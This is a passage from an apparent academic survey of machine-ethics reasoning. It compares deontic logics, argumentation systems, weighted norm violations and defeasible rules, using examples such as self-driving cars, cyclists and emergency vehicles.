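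Singh and Singh acknowledge that reasons can conflict and that resolving them requires further questions about trade-offs. They suggest asking a human in difficult cases. They also note that their theories and court cases reflect a Western democratic perspective, and that personal interest may be a weaker excuse in more collectivist cultures.

### Who gets a say

Liao and colleagues want to include everyone the system affects, because a single stakeholder in charge would tend to neglect the others' interests. But their example counts the household as one stakeholder, although its members may disagree, and it includes no norms from guests whose voices the speaker records.

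The main safeguard against biased norms is that each stakeholder's norms are public, so others can criticise them. This should help expose a manufacturer that writes norms in its own favour, but it does less for people who were never consulted.

The precedence rules are a more serious concern because they determine the outcome in the speaker's case. Liao and colleagues assume that somebody supplies these rules and say only that their source depends on the domain. Their design does prevent stakeholders from promoting themselves. Suppose the legal system takes precedence in emergencies and classifies a conversation as an emergency, but the household has a good objection to that classification. The legal system could then use its precedence to defeat the objection and so keep its precedence. To prevent this, the advisor works out which precedence rules apply before using any of them to revise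 the attacks.

Liao and colleagues also suggest that, in sensitive applications, stakeholders could agree to accept the first attempt that resolves the dilemma, leaving the precedence rules as a last resort. This limit is reasonable, but it doesn't help in cases like the speaker's, where the first two attempts fail.

Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, acknowledge that stakeholders have no control over how the advisor uses their norms. They propose a version in which software representatives debate the dilemma by making claims, asking for reasons, and conceding or withdrawing points. Language models would translate each stakeholder's informal rules into formal norms and turn the debate into a plain-language explanation. This would give stakeholders more influence over the reasoning, but a stakeholder with a more skilful representative might win more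 often, regardless of the merits of its norms.

### Whether values can be ranked

The 2023 advisor does not rank values, because stakeholders may not agree on a ranking. An earlier version ranked them. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana and has to decide whether to alert the police. One extension supports alerting the police and promotes legality and health. The other opposes it and promotes responsibility, privacy, autonomy, service to customers and health.

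They rank legality first and health last. The home should alert the police if one compares the best value in each set, but comparing the worst gives a tie, because both sets include health. As with Corporal O'Reilly's orders, someone must still choose the procedure even when the ranking is complete. Bench-Capon and Modgil compare only the highest-ranked value on each side, and leave sets of values and degrees of promotion to further work.

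Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that designers could infer a society's rankings from its court decisions, or from fables and parables that teach people what to put first. They do not claim that only one ranking is correct. Several may fit the same evidence, and they think some diversity among agents may be welcome. On the road, however, diversity could be dangerous, because a driver who pulls out in front of an oncoming car relies on the other driver to be less reckless.

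In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) accepts that preferences between values may remain subjective and looks for common ground in human needs. He uses Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which runs from basic needs such as food, through safety, belonging and esteem, to self-fulfilment. An ethical agent should not put its own higher needs above someone else's more basic ones.

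This gives the grasshopper a reason to work, because food is a more basic need than the pleasure of playing alone. But it also implies that the ant should share its food, because the grasshopper's survival is more basic than the ant's feast. To justify refusing, at least after repeated offences, Bench-Capon has to appeal to fairness and deterrence, which are not in the hierarchy. Privacy is not on his list of needs either, although he treats its details as open to revision. Before a smart speaker could use the hierarchy, someone would have to decide how basic a need privacy is.

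## Weighing violations by number

A ranking can put a cyclist's safety above making way for an ambulance, but it doesn't show how much more the cyclist's safety matters, or whether several lesser duties could together outweigh a greater one. Another approach gives each norm a numerical penalty for violating it and picks the action with the lowest total penalty. Engesser and Ciabattoni have developed a version that also allows for an agent's uncertainty about the facts.

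### Norms about one thing at a time

In their logic, a norm can have any condition, but what it requires or forbids must be a single statement, such as "the car moves right". This restriction comes partly from Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit school of philosophy in which every command has one goal. A designer who wants an agent to do two things writes two norms. An obligation can't be to do either of two things, so a duty to post a letter never implies a duty to post it or burn it.

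"Moving right is obligatory" and "moving right is forbidden" have no logical connection, so both can be true without a contradiction, and nothing else follows from them. Factual detachment is the only step that involves norms. Everything else is ordinary propositional logic, and checking whether a description is consistent is NP-complete, as it is in propositional logic. Deontic detachment is not automatic, but a condition can mention an obligation, so a library could require Ann to sign the register whenever she *ought* to return a book.

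Some norms, such as Wilma's promise to attend at least one of her two conferences, need a workaround because their content contains an "or". A designer could add the statement "Wilma attends a conference" and link it to the two options through the decision constraint, a formula that excludes impossible combinations of choices.

### Adding up the cost

Each norm n has a positive whole number v(n) as its weight. The cost of a decision d is the sum of the weights of the norms it violates:

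cost(d) = Σ v(n), over all norms n that d violates

The agent picks a decision with the lowest cost. In Jones's case, let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights of (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t).

| What Jones does | Norms violated | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goes and tells | None | 0 |
| Goes without telling | (h, t) | w₂ |
| Stays and does not tell | (⊤, h) | w₁ |
| Stays and tells | (⊤, h) and (¬h, ¬t) | w₁ + w₃ |

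If Jones is not going, only the last two rows are available, and keeping quiet has the lower penalty whatever the weights are. The duty to help stays in the calculation and counts as violated, whereas DAC drops the duty once her absence becomes a constraint.

The weights do matter if Jones can go but cannot tell anyone, because she should then go only if w₁ is greater than w₂. If a designer gave the norm about telling the higher weight, the result would be that she should stay at home, which nobody would conclude from the story. Engesser and Ciabattoni acknowledge that interacting norms need carefully chosen weights.

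The method gives a good result in Smith's case even if both of his norms have a weight of 1. Returning the weapon violates one norm, for a total weight of 1, and so does preventing the crime. Doing neither violates both, for a total of 2. The method doesn't choose between the first two options, but it does imply that Smith should do one of them, which doesn't follow from the grounded extension.

Weights represent exceptions less well. Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest giving a more specific norm a higher weight. Suppose the ban on fences has a weight of 1 and the norm requiring a fence near a cliff has a weight of 2. An owner near a cliff should then put up a fence, which is correct, but the fence still counts as a violation of weight 1 even though the owner has done nothing wrong. Writing the exception into the condition of the ban avoids this.

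### A car that is unsure

Under DAC, the car had two stable extensions, one for moving right and one for staying in place. Engesser and Ciabattoni give the norm to make way, (e, m), a weight of 1 and the norm about cyclists, (c, ¬m), a weight of 2. The car knows that an emergency vehicle is approaching.

| Decision | Cost with a cyclist | Cost without a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
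| Stay put | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the car's sensors show whether the cyclist is there, the car can compare the two numbers in the relevant column. If they don't, its decision can be judged by its objective cost, which depends on the true facts, or by its subjective cost, which depends on the agent's beliefs and assumes the worst about anything they leave open. Moving right could have a cost of 2 and staying put always has a cost of 1, so the car stays put. If there is no cyclist, this is the best decision by the car's beliefs but not by the facts, since moving right would have had a cost of 0.

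Engesser and Ciabattoni assume the worst case because they consider the best case unrealistic and see no reason to treat the possibilities as equally likely. But a car's sensors may well supply a probability. If the car used these weights to minimise the expected weight of its violations, it would move right whenever the chance of a cyclist was below one half, which is alarming. The weights 1 and 2 seem to serve mainly to rank the norms here, since any higher weight for the cyclist would lead to the same worst-case decision. For a car that used probabilities to refuse to move right at a 1% chance of a cyclist, the norm about cyclists would need more than 100 times the weight of the norm to make way.

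### Norms that depend on beliefs

The two ways of judging the car disagree because its norms depend on facts that it may not know. Engesser and Ciabattoni remove the disagreement with the rewritten norms mentioned earlier, which require the car to make way only once it has ruled out a cyclist and forbid it to move right until then. These norms never conflict, so both can have a weight of 1. For the unsure car, moving right violates a norm of weight 1 and staying put violates none, whether judged by its beliefs or by the facts.

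The car is no better informed than before, though. The ambulance still waits behind a car with an empty lane beside it, and this no longer counts as a violation. More seriously, if the car wrongly believes that the lane is empty, it can move into the cyclist's path without violating either norm, because neither depends on whether the cyclist is really there. A designer could use the rewritten norms to guide the car and keep the original ones to judge how well it did.

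Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the subjective and objective costs of every decision are equal, and so the best decisions are the same, under two conditions:

- The problem is *local*. Every norm's condition concerns only the agent's own beliefs. The agent also has a definite belief about whether the norm exists and whether its content holds, unless that is for the agent to decide.
- The problem is *truthful*. Everything the agent believes about matters outside its control is true.

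They also assume that at least one decision is available and that every available decision is consistent with the facts and norms. Truthfulness rules out error but not ignorance, so the car can still be unsure about the cyclist.

Local problems also have a practical advantage, because a program can translate them into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem. It consists of hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, and soft clauses, which a solution may break by paying their weight. The translation has four steps:

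1. Turn each choice, such as m, into a variable, and turn the decision constraint into hard clauses.
2. In each norm's violation condition, replace everything except the agent's choices with "true" or "false", according to the agent's beliefs.
3. For each norm n, add a variable zₙ and hard clauses that make zₙ true exactly when the agent violates n.
4. Add the soft clause ¬zₙ with the weight of n.

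In the rewritten car example, the car has not ruled out a cyclist, so it can't violate the norm to make way, and the variable for that norm is always false. The variable for the other norm is true exactly when m is. Making m true breaks a soft clause and adds a penalty of 1, while making it false adds no penalty, so the car stays where it is.

The translation takes polynomial time, and its solutions are exactly the subjectively best decisions. If the problem is also truthful, they are the objectively best decisions. MaxSAT is hard in the worst case, but good solvers exist. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation and leave non-local problems, such as the original car example, to future work.

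### Weak constraints

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses solvers for answer-set programming (ASP). In ASP, a user describes a problem with rules, and the solver returns answer sets, which are collections of statements that satisfy the rules. An answer set may break weak constraints, each of which has a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level, then at the next level down. The levels therefore rank constraints strictly, while the weights allow trade-offs within a level.

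All the encodings share a core in which the solver guesses, for each action, whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. The core excludes any guess in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, the agent neglects an obligatory action, or the agent does a forbidden one. Weak constraints at level 1 add a penalty of 1 for each obligation or prohibition, so that the solver doesn't add unnecessary ones.

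To encode Ross's paradox, Hatschka and colleagues add a weak constraint at level 2 that charges 1 if posting the letter is not obligatory. These are the most important combinations:

| Posting | Burning | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Neither obligatory nor forbidden | 0 | 1 |
| Obligatory | Obligatory | 0 | 2 |
| Obligatory | Forbidden | 0 | 2 |
| Neither obligatory nor forbidden | Neither obligatory nor forbidden | 1 | 0 |

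The last row is eliminated at level 2, and the first row ranks above the other two at level 1. Two answer sets fit the first row. The agent posts the letter in both, but in one of them it also burns the letter. Adding a rule that nobody can both post and burn a letter removes that answer set. Neither answer set contains a duty to burn the letter.

In their version of Plato's dilemma, a parent has arranged to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. The duty to help the child is at level 3 and the duty to meet the friend is at level 2, so the only answer set has her help the child. That answer set omits the duty to meet the friend, because the core excludes obligations that the agent doesn't fulfil. The only trace of the broken duty is the penalty at level 2. Maximal consistent families leave out broken duties in much the same way.

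Hatschka and colleagues also decide whether a permitted fence must still be white. In their version, a cottage by the sea may have a fence, and they write this exception into both the ban on fences and the norm about white paint, so the duty to paint lapses. This matches their reading of the story, but whoever encodes the norms has to supply that reading.

### Measuring how much norms conflict

The methods above need someone to choose the weights. *Deontic Reasoning Based On Inconsistency Measures* (Arieli, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) instead counts the conflicts in a set of norms and uses constrained input/output logic to work out what follows from the count.

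Suppose you have promised two friends that you will attend a meeting and a third that you will stay away. These promises form two maximal consistent families, one with the first two promises and one with the third. A sceptical reasoner accepts neither a duty to attend nor a duty to stay away, and would still accept neither if you had promised a hundred friends that you would attend.

Arieli and colleagues recommend an action if ruling it out would make the norms more inconsistent. The table shows two ways to measure inconsistency:

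| Measure | No constraint | You must attend | You must stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest norms to remove to restore consistency | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Number of norms involved in a conflict | 3 | 1 | 2 |

By the first measure, a constraint to stay away raises the inconsistency from 1 to 2, and a constraint to attend leaves it at 1. The method therefore recommends attending, which breaks one promise instead of two.

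The choice of measure and rule matters. By the second measure, either constraint reduces the inconsistency, because it settles the conflict. A rule that recommended whatever reduced this measure would therefore recommend both attending and staying away. Of the six measures that Arieli and colleagues study, the first performs best. They prove that when it is used with the rule above, the recommendations never contradict each other and include everything a sceptical reasoner would accept. In Smith's case, the recommendation is to do at least one of the two things.

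The method's recommendations also depend on its testing an action by adding a constraint rather than a fact. If it added facts, a single norm to return a book would not support a recommendation to return it, because Ann's keeping the book would violate the norm without causing an inconsistency. Adding facts would also lead the method to recommend that it not rain if two norms conflicted only when it rained.

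The method counts every norm equally, so the result depends on how people divide up their norms. If the first two friends had extracted a single joint promise, ruling out attendance would no longer increase the inconsistency, and the recommendation would disappear. Merging two sections of a traffic code could have the same effect.

### Many small violations

An agent that minimises a total always has an answer, whereas the car can conclude little more from the grounded extension than that its two norms can't apply together. A car in traffic needs an answer, but a care robot might do better to ask someone when every option is terrible. The robot can't determine when to ask from the lowest total alone, though a designer could set a limit above which it has to ask.

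Adding up violations can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose endangering a cyclist has a weight of 10 and crossing a solid line has a weight of 1. If the only safe route crosses eleven solid lines, a car that minimizes the total will endanger the cyclist. An argument graph doesn't have this problem unless someone builds counting into it.

Adding up lesser duties is sometimes reasonable. Hatschka and colleagues describe a case in which one duty matters more than any of three others but no more than all three together, and they give it three times the weight of each of the others. To keep lesser duties from adding up in this way, they put the more important duty at a higher level.

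Weights alone can have the same effect if they grow fast enough. In the earlier example of a car with four norms, the car sacrificed the cyclist under Joyce's method. Suppose the norms about cyclists, emergency vehicles, solid lines and bus lanes have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If there is a cyclist, the violations add up to 11 for moving right and 4 for staying put, so the car stays put. Without the cyclist, the total for moving right falls to 3, so the car makes way. Each weight is greater than all the lower ones combined, so violations of lesser norms can never outweigh a violation of a greater one, as long as the car violates each norm at most once. If it could violate each norm up to eleven times, powers of 12 would be enough.

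But as Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, under a strict order that puts avoiding collisions first, a self-driving car should never leave the garage, because every journey carries some risk. They also use powers of a base as weights, but choose a small base, so that a large improvement on a lesser norm can outweigh a slight loss on a greater one. This seems right for small risks, but the original objection returns in a milder form, and someone has to decide how small the base should be.

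Another reply is to leave the most serious violations out of the sum. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) plan routes for a simulated car and add up its penalties along the way. On their initial scale of 1 to 3 points, failing to stop for pedestrians carries a penalty of 3, the same as driving into a "Do not enter" street. In one example, a car in emergency mode, which puts speed first, gets 15 points for entering such a street and speeding on four roads. They therefore raise the penalty for violations that could harm people to 50 and add a hard constraint that excludes any plan with such a penalty. For cases like the trolley problem, where every option harms someone, they suggest replacing the constraint with a separate top level that minimises harm.

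The constraint covers only the rules that someone has marked as grave. In one test, a car in emergency mode stops for pedestrians at a crossing, but only after driving there at 85 miles per hour on a road with a limit of 25. Of the two rules, only the one about pedestrians was marked as grave, although speeding also endangers people.

### Where the weights come from

Tummala and Inclezan expect experts in ethics and traffic regulation to set the penalties, and describe their own scale as an illustration. Experts may easily agree that protecting a cyclist matters more than not crossing a solid line, but find it hard to agree on how many times more.

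One response is to ask only for the ranking and calculate the weights from it. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, do this for agents that learn from rewards and penalties. Their program finds the smallest penalties that make an agent respect a given ranking of norms. In one example, a merchant must reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. The penalties are 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important norm has the smaller penalty. This is possible because each penalty has to offset what the agent would gain by breaking the norm, regardless of how much the norm matters. Reviewers who saw only the penalties could easily misread the agent's priorities.

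The calculation for these two norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. It also starts from a ranking, so it justifies the weights only to people who already accept the ranking.

Weights also affect what an agent can tell someone who questions its decision. Tummala and Inclezan's system lists each rule the car broke, when it broke it and the penalty, which is more than many planners offer. From such a list, a car could explain that it did not make way because staying put carried a penalty of 1 and moving right might have carried a penalty of 2. That explanation is accurate, but a passenger in the ambulance would also want to know why the cyclist counts for 2, which whoever chose the number would have to explain.

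## Defeasible rules and other proof systems

Several other proof systems derive obligations from norms and withdraw them when other norms or facts override them. They differ from DAC mainly in how a conclusion can fail. In DAC, an argument fails because another argument rules out a norm it uses, whereas in most of the other systems a conclusion fails because another rule supports the opposite one.

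### Defeasible deontic logic

Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret (2018), in *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic*, describe defeasible deontic logic as perhaps the most developed of the logics of norms with practical applications. Researchers have also used it to supervise learning agents. A user supplies facts, rules and a superiority relation that ranks the rules. Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, distinguish three kinds of rule:

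- A strict rule, a → b, has no exceptions. Whenever a holds, b holds.
- A defeasible rule, a ⇒ b, supports b when a holds, but contrary evidence can block it.
- A defeater, a ⤳ b, can block the conclusion ¬b when a holds, but it does not support b.

Norms are usually defeasible rules, and defeaters are well suited to expressing exemptions. For example, a library may require borrowers to return their books by the due date but exempt its staff. A defeater for staff blocks the duty to return the book without creating a duty to keep it. DAC has no direct counterpart to defeaters, because its norms always produce obligations.

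If the rules are norms, a statement is obligatory when it is defeasibly provable. A statement x is defeasibly provable if it follows from the facts and strict rules alone. Otherwise, it must pass three tests:

1. The opposite of x does not follow from the facts and strict rules alone.
2. Some strict or defeasible rule supports x, and the proof has already established all of that rule's conditions.
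3. Every rule for the opposite of x either has a condition that the proof has refuted or is weaker than some rule for x whose conditions hold.

The self-driving car has an emergency vehicle behind it (e) and a cyclist on its right (c). Its rules are e ⇒ m and c ⇒ ¬m, where m means the car moves right, and the rule about cyclists is stronger. The statement ¬m passes the first test because there are no strict rules, the second because c is a fact, and the third because the only rule for m is weaker. The car must therefore not move right.

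Without the ranking, both m and ¬m fail the third test, so the car has no duty either way. Di Florio and colleagues treat an action as permitted if no duty to refrain from it can be proved, so without the ranking the car gets the same dangerous permission as in Governatori and Mullins's approach.

In the third test, different rules can defeat different opponents. Suppose a caretaker and a librarian tell Ann to lock a door, while a student and a visitor tell her to leave it open. The caretaker outranks the student and the librarian outranks the visitor, but nobody has ranked the other pairs. Ann ought to lock the door, because each order to leave it open is weaker than some order to lock it. If we instead turn the four orders into arguments and compare them in pairs, we get two stable extensions, and Ann leaves the door open in one of them.

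The third test also disregards a rule once the proof refutes one of its conditions. It therefore gives the result Prakken criticised, in which Dixon has a gun because the arguments about his pacifism cancel out.

This behaviour is easier to defend for norms but still has risks. Suppose one norm requires Ann to hold a meeting and another of equal rank forbids it. Anyone who holds a meeting must book a room, but a lower-ranked norm forbids Ann to book rooms. The logic can't prove a duty to hold the meeting, so it derives that Ann must not book a room. That is sensible if she is not going to hold the meeting, but it effectively rules out the meeting while the conflict between the first two norms is unresolved.

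Di Florio and colleagues cite a proof that a program can work out all the conclusions in defeasible logic in polynomial time, whereas constrained input/output logic is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. But defeasible logic has a simpler language, with only basic statements and their negations, so it can't express "or". For example, it can't express a duty for Smith to return the weapon or prevent the crime, and a doorkeeper can't use it to record that a visitor is either a student or a member of staff.

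### Turning the rules into arguments

Di Florio and colleagues also chain rules into arguments, which attack each other when their conclusions are opposed. An argument is justified exactly when its conclusion is defeasibly provable. This result covers a fragment of the logic without strict rules or defeaters, in which no rule can conclude a fact or its opposite. A user therefore can't directly enter the fact that Jones stays at home, because it is the opposite of what her first norm requires. To record her violation, the user would need separate symbols for "Jones helps" and "Jones ought to help".

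The argumentation system of Governatori and colleagues avoids this problem by writing obligations with an operator, so that Oh means "Jones ought to help" and h means that she does. Oh conflicts with O¬h but not with ¬h, so the duty to help survives her failure to help. With ⇒ₒ for rules that produce obligations, Jones's norms become:

- ⇒ₒ h: Jones ought to help.
- h ⇒ₒ t: if she helps, she ought to tell her neighbours.
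- ¬h ⇒ₒ ¬t: if she does not help, she ought not to tell them.

Given ¬h, the system justifies both O¬t, the expected advice not to tell, and Oh, the duty to help that she violated. DAC loses the violated duty once her absence becomes a constraint. The system's language has no "and", so the two duties never combine into a duty to help without telling.

The result depends on the second norm's condition. If that condition is Oh instead of h, Jones's duty to help is enough to trigger the norm. The system then has an argument for Ot and another for O¬t, which attack each other. Neither is justified or rejected, and Governatori and colleagues call such conclusions undetermined. A designer has to decide for each norm whether an obligation can trigger it, whereas DAC's rule L-CT settles this for all norms at once.

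The system also allows chains of reparations. Under the rule b ⇒ₒ r ⊗ y, a borrower ought to return a book (r) and otherwise ought to pay a fine (y). An argument for the fine is incomplete until the reasoner adds an argument that the borrower has not returned the book. Governatori and colleagues call the combined set an "argument agglomeration set".

As they define it, this set need not include an argument that returning the book was obligatory. A defeater that exempted Ann from the due date would therefore leave the fine in place. A designer can avoid this by making the duty an explicit condition of a separate rule, b, Or, ¬r ⇒ₒ y. The exemption then blocks the fine as well.

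Governatori and colleagues state that their system corresponds to a variant of defeasible deontic logic, but they give no proof. The variant is more cautious than the version with three tests. An undecided argument can still prevent another from being justified, so the system does not conclude that Dixon has a gun.

### Explanations that survive new facts

Di Florio and colleagues define a normative explanation as a smallest set of arguments that is enough to justify a conclusion. They ask whether an explanation would still hold if either side in a court case produced further evidence. An explanation is stable if it still works after someone adds any consistent set of further facts that appear as conditions in the rules.

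In one example, the law forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence. A licence lifts this prohibition, but a ban on a particular person overrides the licence, and anyone who becomes insolvent is banned. If a licence holder is insolvent, the explanation for why they may not engage in credit activities is that insolvency leads to a ban, which makes those activities prohibited. This explanation is stable because no other fact mentioned in the rules would overturn it. An explanation based on the licence is not stable because it fails once the court learns of the insolvency.

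Because the encoding treats every justified conclusion of a rule as an obligation, the rule for licence holders has the odd effect of obliging them to engage in credit activities. A defeater would lift the prohibition without creating this duty, but the fragment has no defeaters.

A stability check could help a car with incomplete information about its surroundings by identifying which duties hold only if its sensors have missed nothing. If the car has detected only an approaching emergency vehicle, its duty to move right is unstable because a cyclist might be there. If it has also detected the cyclist, and the rule about cyclists ranks higher, its duty to stay put is stable.

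Such a check takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations of further facts grows exponentially. Di Florio and colleagues report that deciding whether an explanation is stable is co-NP-complete. An agent also can't wait for a stable explanation before it acts, since the explanation for almost any duty with exceptions will be unstable until the agent has ruled them out.

### ASPIC+ and a case with three norms

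*On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning* (2017) describes how ASPIC+ builds arguments from a knowledge base by chaining strict and defeasible rules. Each argument contains smaller ones, and an attack on a smaller argument also counts against the larger one.

In *An ASPIC-based legal argumentation framework for deontic reasoning*, Leendert van der Torre and Serena Villata study an ASPIC-based system for norms that Prakken and Giovanni Sartor developed. In the paper's version, the system has one inference rule, which derives a norm's conclusion from the norm and its conditions. An argument attacks another if its conclusion is the opposite of any intermediate or final conclusion of the other. No argument can attack a norm.

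Van der Torre and Villata show that, before attacks are considered, their system yields the same conclusions as reusable input/output logic with throughput. Adding an operator O to the conclusions of norms keeps facts from being mistaken for obligations, but it also stops norms from chaining, because the norm (h, t) needs h and the reasoner has only Oh. Van der Torre and Villata restore chaining by allowing Oh to satisfy the condition h, much as L-CT does in DAC. They leave reasoning by cases as an open problem.

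The difference from DAC appears in a case with no facts, F = ∅, and three norms, N = {(⊤, p), (p, q), (⊤, ¬q)}. Ann's meeting has this form, where p stands for holding the meeting and q for taking notes.

The ASPIC+ style of system builds three arguments. One concludes p, another extends it to q, and the third concludes ¬q. The arguments for q and ¬q attack each other, but nothing attacks the argument for p. DAC can also combine all three norms into a clash and turn it against any one of them:

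1. (⊤, p), (p, q) ⇒ qᵒ, by chaining.
2. (⊤, ¬q) ⇒ (¬q)ᵒ, by Detach.
3. (⊤, p), (p, q), (⊤, ¬q) ⇒, from lines 1 and 2 by Ax and Cut.
4. (p, q), (⊤, ¬q) ⇒ ¬(⊤, p), from line 3 by R-N.

The argument in line 4 gives DAC an additional stable extension:

| Norms applied | Obligations | ASPIC+ style | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (⊤, p), (p, q) | p and q | Yes | Yes |
| (⊤, p), (⊤, ¬q) | p and ¬q | Yes | Yes |
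| (p, q), (⊤, ¬q) | ¬q | No | Yes |

A sceptical reasoner therefore accepts the duty to hold the meeting in the ASPIC+ style of system but not in DAC.

The ASPIC+ verdict depends on applying norms forwards. A duty comes into force when its condition holds, even if it leads to a conflict further down the chain. Van der Torre and Villata make this precise by proving that each stable extension results from applying the norms one at a time in some order, skipping any norm that would contradict the conclusions already reached. This is the *Greedy* procedure from O'Reilly's case, run once for every possible ranking. No order leads Ann to skip the meeting, because nothing contradicts p.

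DAC's verdict assumes that the norms must be assessed together. The three norms can't all produce their obligations, but removing any one of them resolves the conflict, and nothing in the logic justifies exempting (⊤, p) from removal.

Neither assumption suits every case of this form. Applying norms forwards seems right for Ann's meeting. But suppose a lawyer ought to accept a new job, anyone who accepts it must reveal clients' secrets, and lawyers must not reveal clients' secrets. Many people would reconsider accepting it. An agent that only applies norms forwards would accept the job and discover the conflict later.

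The contrast also depends on (p, q) being defeasible. In ASPIC+, a strict rule from p to q must come with one from ¬q to ¬p. If holding the meeting unavoidably produced notes, the ban on notes would yield an argument against holding it, and p would no longer appear in every stable extension.

Van der Torre and Villata also define the output of the maximal consistent sets of norms, which gives all three rows of the table. They leave finding attacks that produce this output for future work. Van Berkel and Strasser's inapplicability arguments provide such attacks, but only by allowing arguments to target norms.

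### Principles behind the norms

LeSAC, the system in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, builds on ASPIC+ to help designers of autonomous vehicles justify their decisions. It links each norm to a legal or ethical principle, and a ranking of the principles determines which norm prevails. By default, LeSAC compares arguments by the principles behind the last norms they use.

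LeSAC deliberately has no counterpart to inapplicability arguments. In ASPIC+, an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of ranking, and *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* rejects this as having no basis in law. Someone who claims that a norm does not apply must instead offer a competing norm based on a higher-ranked principle. This gives readers a reason for each exception, but it is less convenient when a duty is impossible to fulfil. If Ann's library book has burned, a designer using LeSAC would need a norm and a principle to cancel her duty to return it, whereas one using DAC would need only a constraint.

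In the first driving case, Roger is the only passenger in an autonomous car, travelling with his dog, Pongo. A hypothetical future law gives a sole passenger the responsibilities of a driver. One norm permits passengers not to be sober, but another requires drivers to be sober. The principle behind the drivers' norm ranks higher, so Roger must be sober.

In an accident, the car has to protect Roger before Pongo, because the safety of citizens ranks above the protection of life in general, which ranks above property. If an AI driving system replaced Roger, it would count as property, so the car would have to protect Pongo first.

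The encoding has a gap because the norm about sole passengers implies that Roger *ought* to be a driver, but the norm about sobriety applies to people who *are* drivers. A constitutive norm under which a sole passenger counts as a driver would fix this.

In the second case, a car with passengers meets a dog in the road. The car has these options:

| Option | Consequence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | Endangers the passengers | Rejected, because citizens' safety ranks highest |
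| Drive on | Hurts the dog | Rejected, because the dog's life ranks above property |
| Swerve into a street lamp | Damages the lamp | Rejected, because the designer prefers the tree |
| Swerve into a tree | Damages the car | Accepted |

The duty to swerve applies only because braking hard is ruled out. The principles don't settle the choice between the lamp and the tree, so LeSAC uses the designer's preference. Its explanation lists the norms used, the principles behind the last of those norms, and the relevant part of the ranking, but the designer doesn't have to justify the preference.

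This discretion seems acceptable when the choice is between damaging a lamp and damaging a car. But the tie exists only because someone linked both options to the same principle. A regulator would need to check those links, since a designer could otherwise turn a serious choice into a matter of preference. Both cases are hypothetical, so they offer no evidence of whether regulators or passengers would find the explanations helpful.

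### Controlled sequents

Piazza and Sabatini attach two lists to each sequent, one of what must follow and one of what must not. The lists can concern facts, obligations or permissions. A derivation may include any step that matches a rule, but it is a proof only if every sequent in it passes the check against its lists. Otherwise it is a paraproof, as in Sabatini's calculi.

One of their examples concerns a fine. Drivers ought not to double-park (d), and drivers who double-park although they ought not to must pay a fine (y). The derivation has three steps:

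| Step | Conclusion | Must follow | Must not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fact: d | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Obligation: ¬d | Nothing beyond tautologies | Nothing |
| 3 | Obligation: y | The fact d and the obligation ¬d | The obligation ¬y |

In step 3, the facts include d, and the obligation ¬d comes from step 2. The norms used yield ¬d and y, and ¬y does not follow from these. Every step passes, so the driver must pay.

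The fine depends on both the act and the duty not to do it. Suppose fire engines on call are exempt from the ban, so a designer adds "this is a fire engine on call" to the second list for step 2. If that is a fact, step 2 fails, and so does the derivation of the fine. A library could write its fine in the same way so that exempt staff aren't charged. In DAC, however, a norm's condition can't include an obligation, so the library's fine can depend only on the book being late.

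A designer has to choose the lists carefully, though. If the designer made the norm about the fine require consistency with the facts, as Piazza and Sabatini do in the Jones case, the derivation would fail, because the duty not to double-park contradicts the fact that the driver has double-parked.

The lists can also handle facts that are only presumed. In another example, Mary is an adult, so she is presumably employed and ought to fill in an income-tax form. If she is also a university student, the presumption fails its check, and so does the duty to fill in the form. She ought to pay tuition fees instead. DAC takes its facts as given, so someone would first have to settle whether Mary has a job.

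The check is local because it uses only the facts and the norms in the derivation. Piazza and Sabatini can ignore unused norms, whereas ADAC has to consider every possible attacker. This works because each extension of a smaller set of norms is part of some extension of the larger set, so a duty that belonged to an extension still belongs to one after norms are added. New facts can still invalidate a proof, and so can a new, more specific norm if a designer responds by adding its condition to an older norm's list.

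The local check establishes only that a duty belongs to at least one extension, so the calculus is credulous. Piazza and Sabatini worry that a sceptic would discard viable obligations. One of their examples is Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his father for murder. He ought to prosecute, and he ought not to dishonour his father, but prosecuting his father dishonours him. The calculus proves each duty separately, but a derivation of both together is a paraproof. A sceptic would accept neither duty and so overlook two serious considerations.

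As in Smith's case, though, an agent can't simply act on a credulous conclusion. The proof that Euthyphro ought to prosecute doesn't show that there is an equally good opposing proof. Without a ranking, the car could prove that it ought to move right and do so without looking for a proof that it ought not to. The cautious approach that Arieli and colleagues prefer avoids this problem, but it gives Euthyphro and the car no guidance. A designer could use credulous proofs to find candidate duties, then check whether fulfilling one would violate another before the agent acts. If it would, the agent still needs a ranking or a person to decide.

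## Comparison with the modal, agency and event logics of machine ethics

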